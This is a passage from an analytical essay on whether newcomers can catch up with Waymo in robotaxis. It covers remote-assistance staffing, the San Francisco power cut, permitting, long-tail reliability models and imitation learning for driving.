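By February 2026, Waymo, Pony.ai, WeRide, Baidu, Tesla and Zoox had all carried passengers without a human driver. If "solved" means having done that with members of the public, Khosrowshahi was right about the companies on his list that had done so. For the others, his claim was more a forecast. Waabi had announced only the week before that it would expand from trucks to robotaxis, and in August Uber was still waiting for the Nuro and Wayve services to launch.

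If "solved" means matching the leader's failure rate, he offered no evidence for the claim. He called only Waymo safer than humans, and he gave no failure rate for any company. Semafor's *Uber CEO* (2025) reports that he thinks driverless cars must be around 10 times safer than humans before people will trust them. Based on Tesla's figure for the average American driver, that would mean at most one major collision every 6.6 million miles.

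Khosrowshahi also made more cautious statements. On the same call he said that the real world can produce unexpected circumstances, such as a blackout in San Francisco that Waymo's cars had handled badly. Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), published that day under his name, call driverless cars "still far from capable" of the reliability and reach that customers and cities expect. The week before, Uber had taken the cars off its app in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas during winter storms, at its partners' request. Later that month, he included "the models have to get there" in a list of what the industry still needed, according to *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026).

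These statements are consistent if he meant that several companies have solved driving in certain places and weather. Both also suit Uber. If driving software were plentiful, Uber's suppliers would have little bargaining power, and according to the written remarks, as the "technology commoditizes", the company that brings in the passengers will capture much of the value. If robotaxis were unreliable, passengers would still need Uber's human drivers. Uber's investments are not strong evidence of what it believes either, because it buys rides from Waymo and so has reason to fund Waymo's competitors even if it is unsure they will succeed.

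Nvidia gives away models and sells the computers on which developers train, simulate and drive, so it gains from every company that tries to build a driverless car, even if most of them fail. These commercial interests don't make Uber or Nvidia wrong, and Nvidia's published models at least let outsiders test its claims, which Waymo's lessons do not.

A larger gap in the case is that the companies now carrying passengers without a driver developed their own systems over years, before anyone could download Alpamayo. Their success is good evidence that several capable teams can build a driverless car, but it doesn't show that a newcomer can do it quickly from bought parts. Uber expects to offer rides in cars with Nvidia's technology in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 and in 28 cities by 2028. The failure rates of those cars will be the first direct evidence of whether a newcomer can.

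## The view that running the service is harder to copy than the driving

A third view is that rivals will find the organisation that runs the service harder to copy than the driving. On this view, a newcomer that built a car as reliable as Waymo's from bought parts would still lack that organisation.

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that although the driver's seat is empty, the industry has not really removed the person: "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He guessed that remote staff do more than passengers realise. He also said that robotaxis were not yet economical because the cars cost too much to buy, operate and maintain. Companies have since disclosed enough to check part of what he said.

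### Who helps the car, and whether they steer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise and that the truck decides whether and how to act. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, May Mobility and Motional (Hyundai's self-driving company) described a similar arrangement. Only Tesla said its staff may sometimes drive the car. The table combines the companies' letters with later answers from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

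| Company | Where remote staff sit | Can they drive the car? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | No | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
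| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | No | Not given |

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The low speed limit on remote driving makes the video delay less dangerous. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the operator sees the car 1.3 metres behind its actual position at 10 mph and 4 metres behind at 30 mph. Low speed does not remove the risk, and some of Tesla's reported crashes involved remote operators. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

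Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Karpathy was right that people are still involved, but if he meant that they do most of the driving, he was wrong, because nobody could drive 43 cars at once. Other companies have needed more staff per car. According to Human Progress, Pony.ai had one remote operator for every 20 cars in early 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30. Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate of six cars per remote worker today and 26 by 2035.

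These ratios may not measure the same thing. Waymo's is based on the number of people at their desks at a given moment. Staffing 70 desks around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each. By that count, there are about ten cars per employee.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request remote help. California's third-quarter figures partly make up for this, showing that Waymo's remote team helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles. But they probably omit most requests, because Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" before an agent answers.

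### One ride that goes wrong

A robotaxi carrying a passenger turns into a street where cones block half the road and a traffic officer is waving cars away. The car can't determine whether the street is closed or only narrowed, so it stops and requests help. In Motional's design, the request includes the scene and the car's proposed plan. At Waymo, software sends each request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agent looks at the scene and tells the car to take another route. Wong describes a Pony.ai operator who gives this instruction when a traffic officer turns vehicles back at a temporary closure.

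The car then plans the turn itself, and waits if a cyclist is in the way. Waymo says an answer usually arrives within seconds and that the car can reject it. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles it detects, but if it requested help because it couldn't determine whether a sign applied, it has little to check the answer against.

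If advice does not free the car, Waymo's rider support staff call the passenger, who can stay or get out. A specialist team, all in the United States, talks to the police and arranges a tow. A Tesla operator might back the car out at low speed. Otherwise, the company has to send someone to drive the car away.

A fire engine stuck behind a robotaxi can't wait long. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the remote staff still can't move the car, the company can release it for a firefighter to drive.

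The companies learn from these episodes. Motional says it can train its system on paths that its agents have reviewed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares, so they don't show how far the total number of requests fell, but better driving clearly changes what the remote staff have to do.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, expects robotaxi services to keep needing human staff. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he argues that even a safe robotaxi will sometimes stop mid-journey because it can't handle a situation safely, and will then need a human.

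### How many people a fleet needs

The number of agents busy at any moment is the number of cars, times the requests each car makes per hour, times the minutes per request, divided by 60. In February Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. At one stopped car every 200 miles, the fleet would make 120 requests an hour. If each takes a minute, two agents can handle them. Most of the 70 agents must therefore be handling other requests, such as checking whether a car is clean, or be on duty to cover busy periods.

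The calculation assumes that cars get stuck independently. When one event leaves many cars stuck at once, requests per car can rise many times over within minutes, while the number of agents stays the same. The table shows how many agents 800 cars would keep busy.

| Requests per car per hour | Agents busy, one-minute requests | Agents busy, three-minute requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 40 |
| 4 | 53 | 160 |
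| 10 | 133 | 400 |

If each of the 800 cars asked for help four times an hour and each request took three minutes to answer, 70 agents doing nothing else could answer 1,400 requests an hour. Each car would get an answer every 34 minutes instead of every 15, and would spend the extra 19 minutes waiting, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company had introduced these checks early on out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

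Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The company detected the first dark traffic signals around noon. At about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back to depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation began to rise far above the usual number, and cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.

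According to the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The city warned that it could not separate all of Waymo's effects from those of the power cut. It also said that dispatchers had struggled to get an effective response from the same hotline six months earlier, so Waymo had some warning.

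A simple shortage of agents does not fully explain the failure. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Spread over the six hours before the suspension, that is about 1,200 an hour. Even if every crossing had produced a one-minute request, 20 agents could have kept up. The requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than a minute, or needed a certificate that too few agents held. Waymo has not said which. Waymo's representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars at a hearing in March, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

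Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo had nearly six hours between the first dark signals and the suspension. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who helps one car at a time may not see which car has to move first.

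The power cut is good evidence that running a fleet is difficult, since Waymo, the most experienced American operator, got it wrong, but it is weaker evidence that rivals can't catch up. By the end of January Waymo had set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to notify cars that a whole district has lost power so that they send fewer requests. Rivals can read about both measures in Waymo's public filing. The measures also reduce the number of requests instead of adding staff, so part of the organisation's problem was a driving problem. A rival whose cars stop more often will need more people per car, however well it manages them.

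### Depots, streets and emergency crews

Waymo's letter to Markey lists the people it needs in each city besides the remote agents: mechanics, electricians for the chargers, builders for the depots, staff who prepare cars for passengers, security guards and specialist drivers who test the technology. The letter gives no costs. James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, told KrASIA that his company has a similar workforce and that the number of staff per car won't rise much as the fleet grows (*Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*).

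Mapping takes less time than a rival might expect. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides there in months. Waymo served six cities in February and 11 by mid-June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). A newcomer's first city will probably take longer, because Waymo has done this many times.

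Dealing with emergency crews takes training on both sides. By December 2025 Waymo had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. California has since made some of this work compulsory. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and The Robot Report says companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. If a police officer reports a traffic violation by a driverless car, the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A competitor with 50 cars needs a hotline staffed at all hours, just as Waymo does, but has revenue from far fewer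 rides to pay for it.

Insurance may also favour the leader. An insurer can price Waymo's risk using data from hundreds of millions of driverless miles, while a newcomer has driven few.

### Permits and vehicle certification

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from the motor vehicle department to drive and from the utilities regulator to carry passengers. Airports issue their own permits, and by January Waymo had access to five airports in the state.

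The motor vehicle department requires 50,000 miles of testing at each permit phase. It also requires a structured safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicles, software and operations are safe. The mileage is a small obstacle, since twenty test cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish a phase in 25 days. The safety case takes more work. A permit also does not guarantee permanent access, as California's freeway order to Waymo showed in November.

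Money and staff don't help a company launch a driverless service where no rules allow one. In February, New York City had no rules under which any company could offer fully driverless rides, so Waymo was testing there with a human on board. A lack of rules holds back the leader as much as its followers, and may even give the followers time to catch up.

Federal vehicle certification matters most to companies that remove the steering wheel. In the United States, a manufacturer certifies for itself that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, granted Zoox an exemption. Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab meets every applicable standard.

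NHTSA opened query AQ26002 on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put the first few Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and data behind Tesla's certification that the car meets federal safety standards. NHTSA will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to a car without ordinary controls. The query is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules, and Cybercabs were still carrying passengers in December. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's reasoning, the company may have to seek an exemption or change the vehicle. A follower can avoid the question by using cars with ordinary controls, as Waymo does with its Jaguars.

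### Whether a rival can buy the organisation

The main reply to the third view is that companies can buy almost all of these parts. Uber offers to supply infrastructure, fleet operations and customers to companies that have only a driving system. S&P Global Mobility reports that Uber has set aside more than $100 million for charging hubs and is buying at least 20,000 Lucid cars with Nuro's driving system and 10,000 from Rivian. Competitors could also hire outside firms for some of the work, as Waymo does. Vendors help oversee Waymo's remote agents in the Philippines, and other partners support its local operations.

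Uber also says it can run robotaxis more efficiently than their makers. In Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis*, Uber reports that Waymo's cars on its app in Austin and Atlanta make 30% more trips a day than cars on robotaxi-only platforms. Human drivers cover the busiest hours, so fewer robotaxis sit idle at other times. The figure comes from Uber, which wants robotaxi makers as customers, and it may partly reflect differences between cities.

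A follower that buys the parts still has to make them work together. During the power cut, cars, remote agents, hotline staff and managers all had to react to the same event. If a developer, Uber and a depot company share those jobs, they have to agree in advance who answers the fire brigade and who may take the whole fleet off the road. Weaknesses in that arrangement may not show while the fleet is small, just as Waymo's own checks had coped with smaller power cuts.

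The evidence on cost is thin, but remote staff do not look like the main expense. With 70 agents on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week, each ride uses less than two minutes of paid staff time. That is about 88 cents per ride at an assumed $30 an hour, which is probably too high for the Philippines. Vehicles, depots and expansion need far more capital, and Waymo raised $16 billion in February. That sum would be out of reach for most start-ups, though not for Amazon or Tesla.

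A service in one city may not need Waymo's scale to pay for itself. China Services Info's *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet* reports that WeRide expects to make a profit in Abu Dhabi with about 200 vehicles, each getting 15 to 20 ride requests a day. WeRide already seems to use its cars about as heavily as Waymo, whose cars averaged about 19 paid rides a day in February. Size still helps. AAP's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* reports that Pony.ai plans to share charging, service centres and remote staff between its robotaxis and its new light trucks.

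The evidence suggests that building the operation takes less time than making the driving reliable. Motional trains a remote agent in about 60 days. Pony.ai gives new staff about a month of training, then typically has an experienced colleague supervise them for six months. Opening another city can take Waymo months, whereas Karpathy's team at Tesla spent five years on two or three nines of reliability. A follower can also build the organisation while its software is still improving. Tesla did so in Austin, where it began selling rides in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and later removed the monitors.

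## Why rare situations make each gain in reliability cost more

A company that is catching up can build its organisation while its software improves, so reliability usually determines how long it takes. Karpathy says each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work, while Dolgov says each takes ten times as much as the one before. Much of the difference depends on how thick the long tail is, meaning how much of driving consists of very rare situations. If the tail is thin, a car that has met the common situations has met nearly everything, but if it is thick, there are always many situations the car has not met.

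### A model of the tail

Suppose we rank the kinds of driving situation from most common to rarest, and the chance that the next situation is of the k-th kind is C/k^a, where C is a constant and a is greater than 1 (otherwise the chances could not add up to 100%). If a is 2, the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first. If a is 1.5, it is about a thirtieth as common, so a smaller a means a thicker tail, with rare kinds making up more of the driving. Suppose also that the car fails the first time it meets each kind of situation and handles that kind from then on.

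After n situations, the chance that the car has never met a kind with probability p is (1 − p)^n. That chance is close to 0 if p is well above 1/n and close to 1 if p is well below it. The boundary between met and unmet kinds therefore lies near rank K, where C/K^a = 1/n, which gives K = (Cn)^(1/a). The kinds rarer than that add up to about C × K^(1−a)/(a − 1) of all driving. Substituting for K gives

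share of driving in unmet kinds ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

If situations arrive at a steady rate per mile, n can represent miles driven. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the same curve for a program that memorises labelled examples and fails on anything new. He also showed that for a thin, geometric tail, where each kind is rarer than the one before by a constant factor, the share of situations of a kind not yet met falls roughly as 1/n.

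The table shows what these curves imply for one more nine, and for a follower that has driven a hundredth of the leader's miles.

| Tail | Total miles for a tenfold cut in failures | Follower's failure rate, compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 10 times as many | 100 times as high |
| a = 3 | 32 times | 22 times |
| a = 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| a = 1.5 | 1,000 times | 4.6 times |

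Dolgov's rule matches the geometric tail if work is proportional to miles. Karpathy's rule requires an even easier case, a fixed list of equally rare situations. Hutter shows that with m equally likely kinds of situation, the share not yet met after n encounters falls as e^(−n/m), so each nine takes the same number of extra miles. In the earlier example of 10,000 situations, each occurring once in ten million miles, a fleet would need about 23 million miles for each nine. Waymo's fleet drives that far in six weeks.

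Karpathy was talking about work, though, and each mile can come to take less work to collect. If a company's fleet and data grow a hundredfold every two years, it gains one nine every two years even when a is 2. Tesla was selling more cars throughout Karpathy's time there, so his experience doesn't rule out a thick tail. But that growth can't continue for long. Suppose Waymo kept driving 3.9 million miles a week and improved only by meeting new kinds of situation on the road. Starting from its 271.3 million driverless miles in June, it would need about 12 years to gain another nine if the tail is geometric and about 130 years if a is 2.

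### What a thick tail does to a follower

The last column of the table shows that the thicker the tail, the smaller the leader's advantage from a given lead in miles, although people who say that followers can't catch up often cite the tail's thickness. A leader that has driven 100 times as far as a follower has met many more kinds of situation, but in a thick tail most of those additional kinds are so rare that they account for little driving. To fail no more than twice as often as the leader, a follower would need half of the leader's miles with a geometric tail, but only an eighth with the thicker tail where *a* = 1.5.

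A thick tail still makes a fixed standard hard to reach. If regulators require a failure rate ten times lower than the follower's, the follower needs ten times its present miles with a geometric tail and 1,000 times with a equal to 1.5. A leader that already meets the standard has a valuable lead, even if its failure rate has almost stopped falling. If neither company meets it, the follower may come close to the leader while both still fall short. Musk and Dolgov's argument therefore holds only if the tail is long and the leader is already reliable enough.

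### Fixing failures one at a time

Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that a company can't make its cars safe enough just by driving them and fixing failures as they occur. In Koopman (2018), *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, he compares two cars that each drive a billion miles and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a 1-billion-mile test it meets each kind about ten times, for a total of about 1,000 surprises, and with luck its engineers fix every kind. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. It also has about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all of them are of different kinds. Its engineers fix about 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds, which raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to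 1.01 million.

Before the test, nobody could have told the cars apart by their failure rates. The useful evidence is how often failures repeat. If most of a company's new failures resemble old ones, its engineers can work through a list of known problems. But when nearly every failure is new, they are in the same position as the second car's engineers, and a long record of repairs is little help in predicting whether the car will fail in the next mile.

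Koopman's example also assumes that every repair works. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. With a thick tail, even one such fault can offset many repairs. The second car's 1,000 repairs together prevent one surprise per 100 million miles, so a single new fault that appears once in 100 million miles would cancel their combined benefit.

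Some repairs don't work. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses, which persisted after a school district tried to help with the training. He suspects that end-to-end models make this worse, because engineers can't easily tell which new data will fix a fault, but he calls this speculation.

He also explains why there may be so many kinds of rare situations. Many difficult situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs appear in any reasonable set of training data, but these combinations may not.

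The number of possible interactions also grows quickly inside the software. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a new problem. The post puts the number of places where problems can occur at 100^6, or a trillion. Counting each group of six different subsystems only once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one by one. If such interactions cause 30% of failures, eliminating all the others still leaves that 30%, a gain of only about half a nine.

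A growing fleet encounters new rare situations faster than its engineers can deal with them. According to Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, each tenfold increase in fleet size turns another set of rare situations into regular problems. One of his examples is a Waymo car that could not handle a road closed by a grass fire near San Francisco, so a police officer had to get in and move it. He argues that this is tolerable as an isolated event, but not when a million cars are on the road.

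The ranked-frequency model gives the same result. Suppose a is 2, and both the fleet's weekly mileage and its total mileage grow tenfold. The failure rate per mile falls to about a third, but the fleet has about three times as many failures a week. The operator can therefore truthfully report that its cars have become much safer per mile, even though the city's fire department is having more trouble with them.

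### How little an ordinary mile teaches

In the model so far, one encounter is enough to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that learning is harder for a deep network, because most recorded driving contains almost no information about dangerous events.

Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of recordings, calculates how each one would change the parameters, and averages those changes. Liu and Feng divide the recordings into safety-critical ones and ordinary ones. Even if the ordinary recordings' effects on safety cancel out on average, they still add noise to every batch.

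Liu and Feng prove that if critical recordings make up a share 10^(−r) of the data, the ordinary average has at least 10^r times the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical ones. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they gave a share of one in a million as an example. At that share, the variance is at least a million times as high. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of recordings, the software would need at least a million times as many recordings to be equally precise. Standard methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios up to about a thousand to one.

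Liu and Feng's theorem probably overstates the problem in a well-trained network. It assumes that ordinary and critical recordings affect the parameters equally strongly, which they expect mainly at the start of training. Once a network predicts ordinary driving well, ordinary recordings should affect its parameters only weakly.

Liu and Feng also say that whether the distribution has a long tail is "not essential" to the problem. They have a point, because their mechanism makes each nine harder to reach than the last even if there are few kinds of dangerous situation. As a car gets safer, it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. If each nine requires about the same number of these moments as the last, it takes ten times as many miles, which agrees with Dolgov's rule. The thickness of the tail matters when a company also has to discover new kinds of dangerous situation.

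A company can reduce the noise by training mainly on critical moments, but it first has to find them. Liu and Feng explain that crashes alone aren't enough, because the network must also be trained on near misses. Even a recording of a crash may be uneventful until the last few seconds. And some dangers come from a series of individually harmless errors, such as misidentifying an object in frame after frame.

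This weakens any comparison based on total miles. A follower that keeps the right thousandth of its recordings may learn more than a leader that trains on everything. But a company can't select events that its fleet never encountered. Liu and Feng also propose making models reason better, so that they need fewer examples, and preventing dangerous situations, for instance with formal safety rules or roadside sensors. Companies can also create rare cases artificially.

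### Where the model is too simple

The ranked-frequency model treats each kind of situation as separate, but a car that learns to avoid a ladder in the road will probably avoid a plank too. If the car learned as much from each encounter as it previously did from ten, the effect would be the same as driving ten times as far. With a equal to 2, failures would fall to about a third, but a further tenfold cut would still take 100 times the miles. Generalising by a fixed factor reduces failures without changing the multiple of miles needed for each further tenfold cut.

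However, it could help a follower a great deal. If a follower's model learned 100 times as much from each mile as the leader's, the follower would match a leader with 100 times its mileage, no matter how thick the tail is.

In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied what happens when situations share parts. They trained networks on artificial data built in layers by rules, much as grammar builds sentences. The rules' frequencies followed the same kind of power law as in the ranked-frequency model, so some rules were common and others rare. A rule learned from one example could help with many others.

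When sorting examples into classes, the networks needed a lot of data before they improved much, and shared structure determined how long this first stage lasted. After that, the rare rules determined how much data each later gain required, and the error fell at the same rate as for Hutter's memorising program. When the networks predicted the next symbol in a sequence, the layered structure determined how fast the error fell in the long run, and the rarity of the rules affected only the details.

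Driving involves both tasks. Recognising a hand-held stop sign is classification, while predicting a cyclist's path is more like continuing a sequence. The thickness of the tail may therefore be a good guide to how hard it is to improve one part of the system and a poor guide for another. Edwin Olson, chief executive of May Mobility, made a similar distinction when he told Tech Brew (2026) that general-purpose vision software does "a pretty good job" with odd sights, but that situations which require reasoning about people are trickier.

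Networks can also fail to generalise in cases that people handle easily. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones. People in yellow raincoats are a common sight, so Koopman defines an edge case by what is rare in the training data rather than by what seems strange to us. Which situations count as rare therefore depends partly on each company's data, and a follower might have gaps that the leader has never had.

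Another simplification is the assumption that situations occur independently. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that many occur together, such as unusual costumes at Halloween or a blizzard that affects every car in a city. A hundred cars driving through the same blizzard cover many miles but provide data on only one storm. They may also all fail before anyone can fix the fault, as happened to some extent in the San Francisco power cut.

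Some old knowledge also goes out of date as new vehicles, road layouts and habits appear. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Koopman (2025) says that each software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience as evidence of safety. Earlier experience must also lose some of its value as a source of learning.

This helps followers. By the earlier figures, Waymo led Tesla about 270 to 1 in total driverless miles but only about 7 to 1 in weekly ones. With a equal to 2, and if driverless miles were the only source of learning, Tesla's failure rate would be about 16 times Waymo's based on total miles and less than three times based on weekly miles. The actual ratio would depend on how quickly old miles lose their value. Most knowledge about pedestrians presumably stays useful for decades, while knowledge about a particular detour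 may be useful for only a week.

Finally, a car can meet something new without crashing. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that cars will have to detect surprises and stay safe while uncertain. When Waymo's cars stop and request help, they may sometimes be avoiding crashes in this way. A follower could then be safe with a much less capable driving model, though it would have more delays and need more remote staff. But Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations where it should request help.

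### What companies have measured

Few studies directly measure how common rare driving situations are. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, report that Waymo researchers picked out 11 rare kinds of scenario, including flocks of birds and out-of-control motorcycles, from 6.4 million miles of driving. Together they made up 0.03% of the data, or about 1,900 miles if that share is by distance. This confirms that even a large collection holds few examples of each kind. But researchers can't use these 11 kinds to estimate how common rare situations are overall, because the Waymo team chose them from situations it had already seen.

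Waymo has published better evidence on how driving models improve. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes on 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of a scene, already reduced to a map, traffic lights and the positions of road users, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

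The prediction error fell roughly as a power of the computing used for training, which is the shape that the ranked-frequency model predicts for data. But a power law plus a constant fitted much better. The constant means that the error was approaching a floor that more computing would not lower. Part of this floor may be real uncertainty about what people will do, but Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect the limited size of the dataset, overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene. If they are right, a company could lower the floor with better data.

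They also found that the best way to use ten times as much computing is to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more examples. They suggest this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of it to see less common behaviour. Needing that much data would favour companies with large fleets.

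Learning from other people's driving could reduce that advantage. When Baniodeh and colleagues hid the Waymo car's movements during training, the models still learned to predict them from the movements of other road users. Ten miles of observed driving improved the models as much as two to three miles of demonstrated driving. However, all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so a follower using someone else's recordings may need more observed miles to get the same improvement.

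In the most relevant test, the models controlled a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Failures fell as training compute rose, again roughly as a power law plus a constant. This is good evidence that lower prediction error improves driving, not just scores on recordings. But a scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so waiting too long at a junction counted the same as hitting somebody.

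The study therefore doesn't show what it would take to cut crashes per million miles tenfold. Its computing budgets covered little more than a hundredfold range, which Baniodeh and colleagues say is too narrow to establish a power law for the driving measures. The data also contained few severe events. Its 5.6 million miles would include eight or nine major collisions at the average American rate in Tesla's figures, and trained safety drivers presumably had fewer. A model could keep improving on the average scenario in such data while its rate of severe crashes barely changed.

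Fixed tests become less informative as the models improve. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes how a better driving model's remaining failures occur in rarer situations, so an unchanged set of scenarios no longer reveals them. Baniodeh and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which a different team trained end-to-end models on 30,000 hours of driving. Performance again followed a power law in the amount of data, and raising the share of long-tail scenarios brought significant gains. The second result is more encouraging for a follower, which can change the mix of its training data much sooner than it can match the leader's mileage.

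## Why imitating recorded driving does not reproduce its reliability

A follower that cannot match the leader's mileage might try to copy the leader's driving instead. It could use imitation learning, in which engineers train a model to reproduce what drivers did in recordings. The drivers can be the company's own staff, its customers or, in principle, a competitor's robotaxis. The resulting car may drive well most of the time, but it tends to be less reliable than the drivers it copies. Recordings of good driving contain few mistakes, and therefore few examples of recovering from them.

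### How a model learns from recordings

One clear case is Waymo's early model ChauffeurNet, which was trained on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, cut into some 26 million examples (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). Each example pairs a picture from above of the 80 by 80 metres around the car with the path the driver then took. The picture shows the lanes, traffic lights, other road users and intended route.

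In training, the model receives the picture and outputs ten points for the car to pass through over the next two seconds. The training software measures how far these points are from the driver's path and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the model's paths are close to human paths, including in recordings that the researchers kept out of training.

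If the model proposes a path 20 centimetres too far to the right during training, the software records a small error and goes on to the next recorded example, where the human driver is still in the middle of the lane. On the road, the car would follow the proposed path, and the model would have to continue from 20 centimetres too far to the right.

### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much an imitating model's mistakes can add up over a drive. Suppose the model chooses the wrong action in a share e of the situations the expert met, a drive has T steps, and a bad step adds at most one penalty point. They proved that the model's total penalty for the drive can exceed the expert's by up to e × T² points.

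If e is 0.0001 and the model makes ten decisions a second for one minute, T is 600 and the bound is 36 points. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the learner's "inability to get back on track" after a mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. Engineers first train a model on the expert's drives, then let it drive and record the situations it gets into, including the bad ones. The expert supplies the right action for each situation, and the engineers add these examples to the data, retrain the model and repeat.

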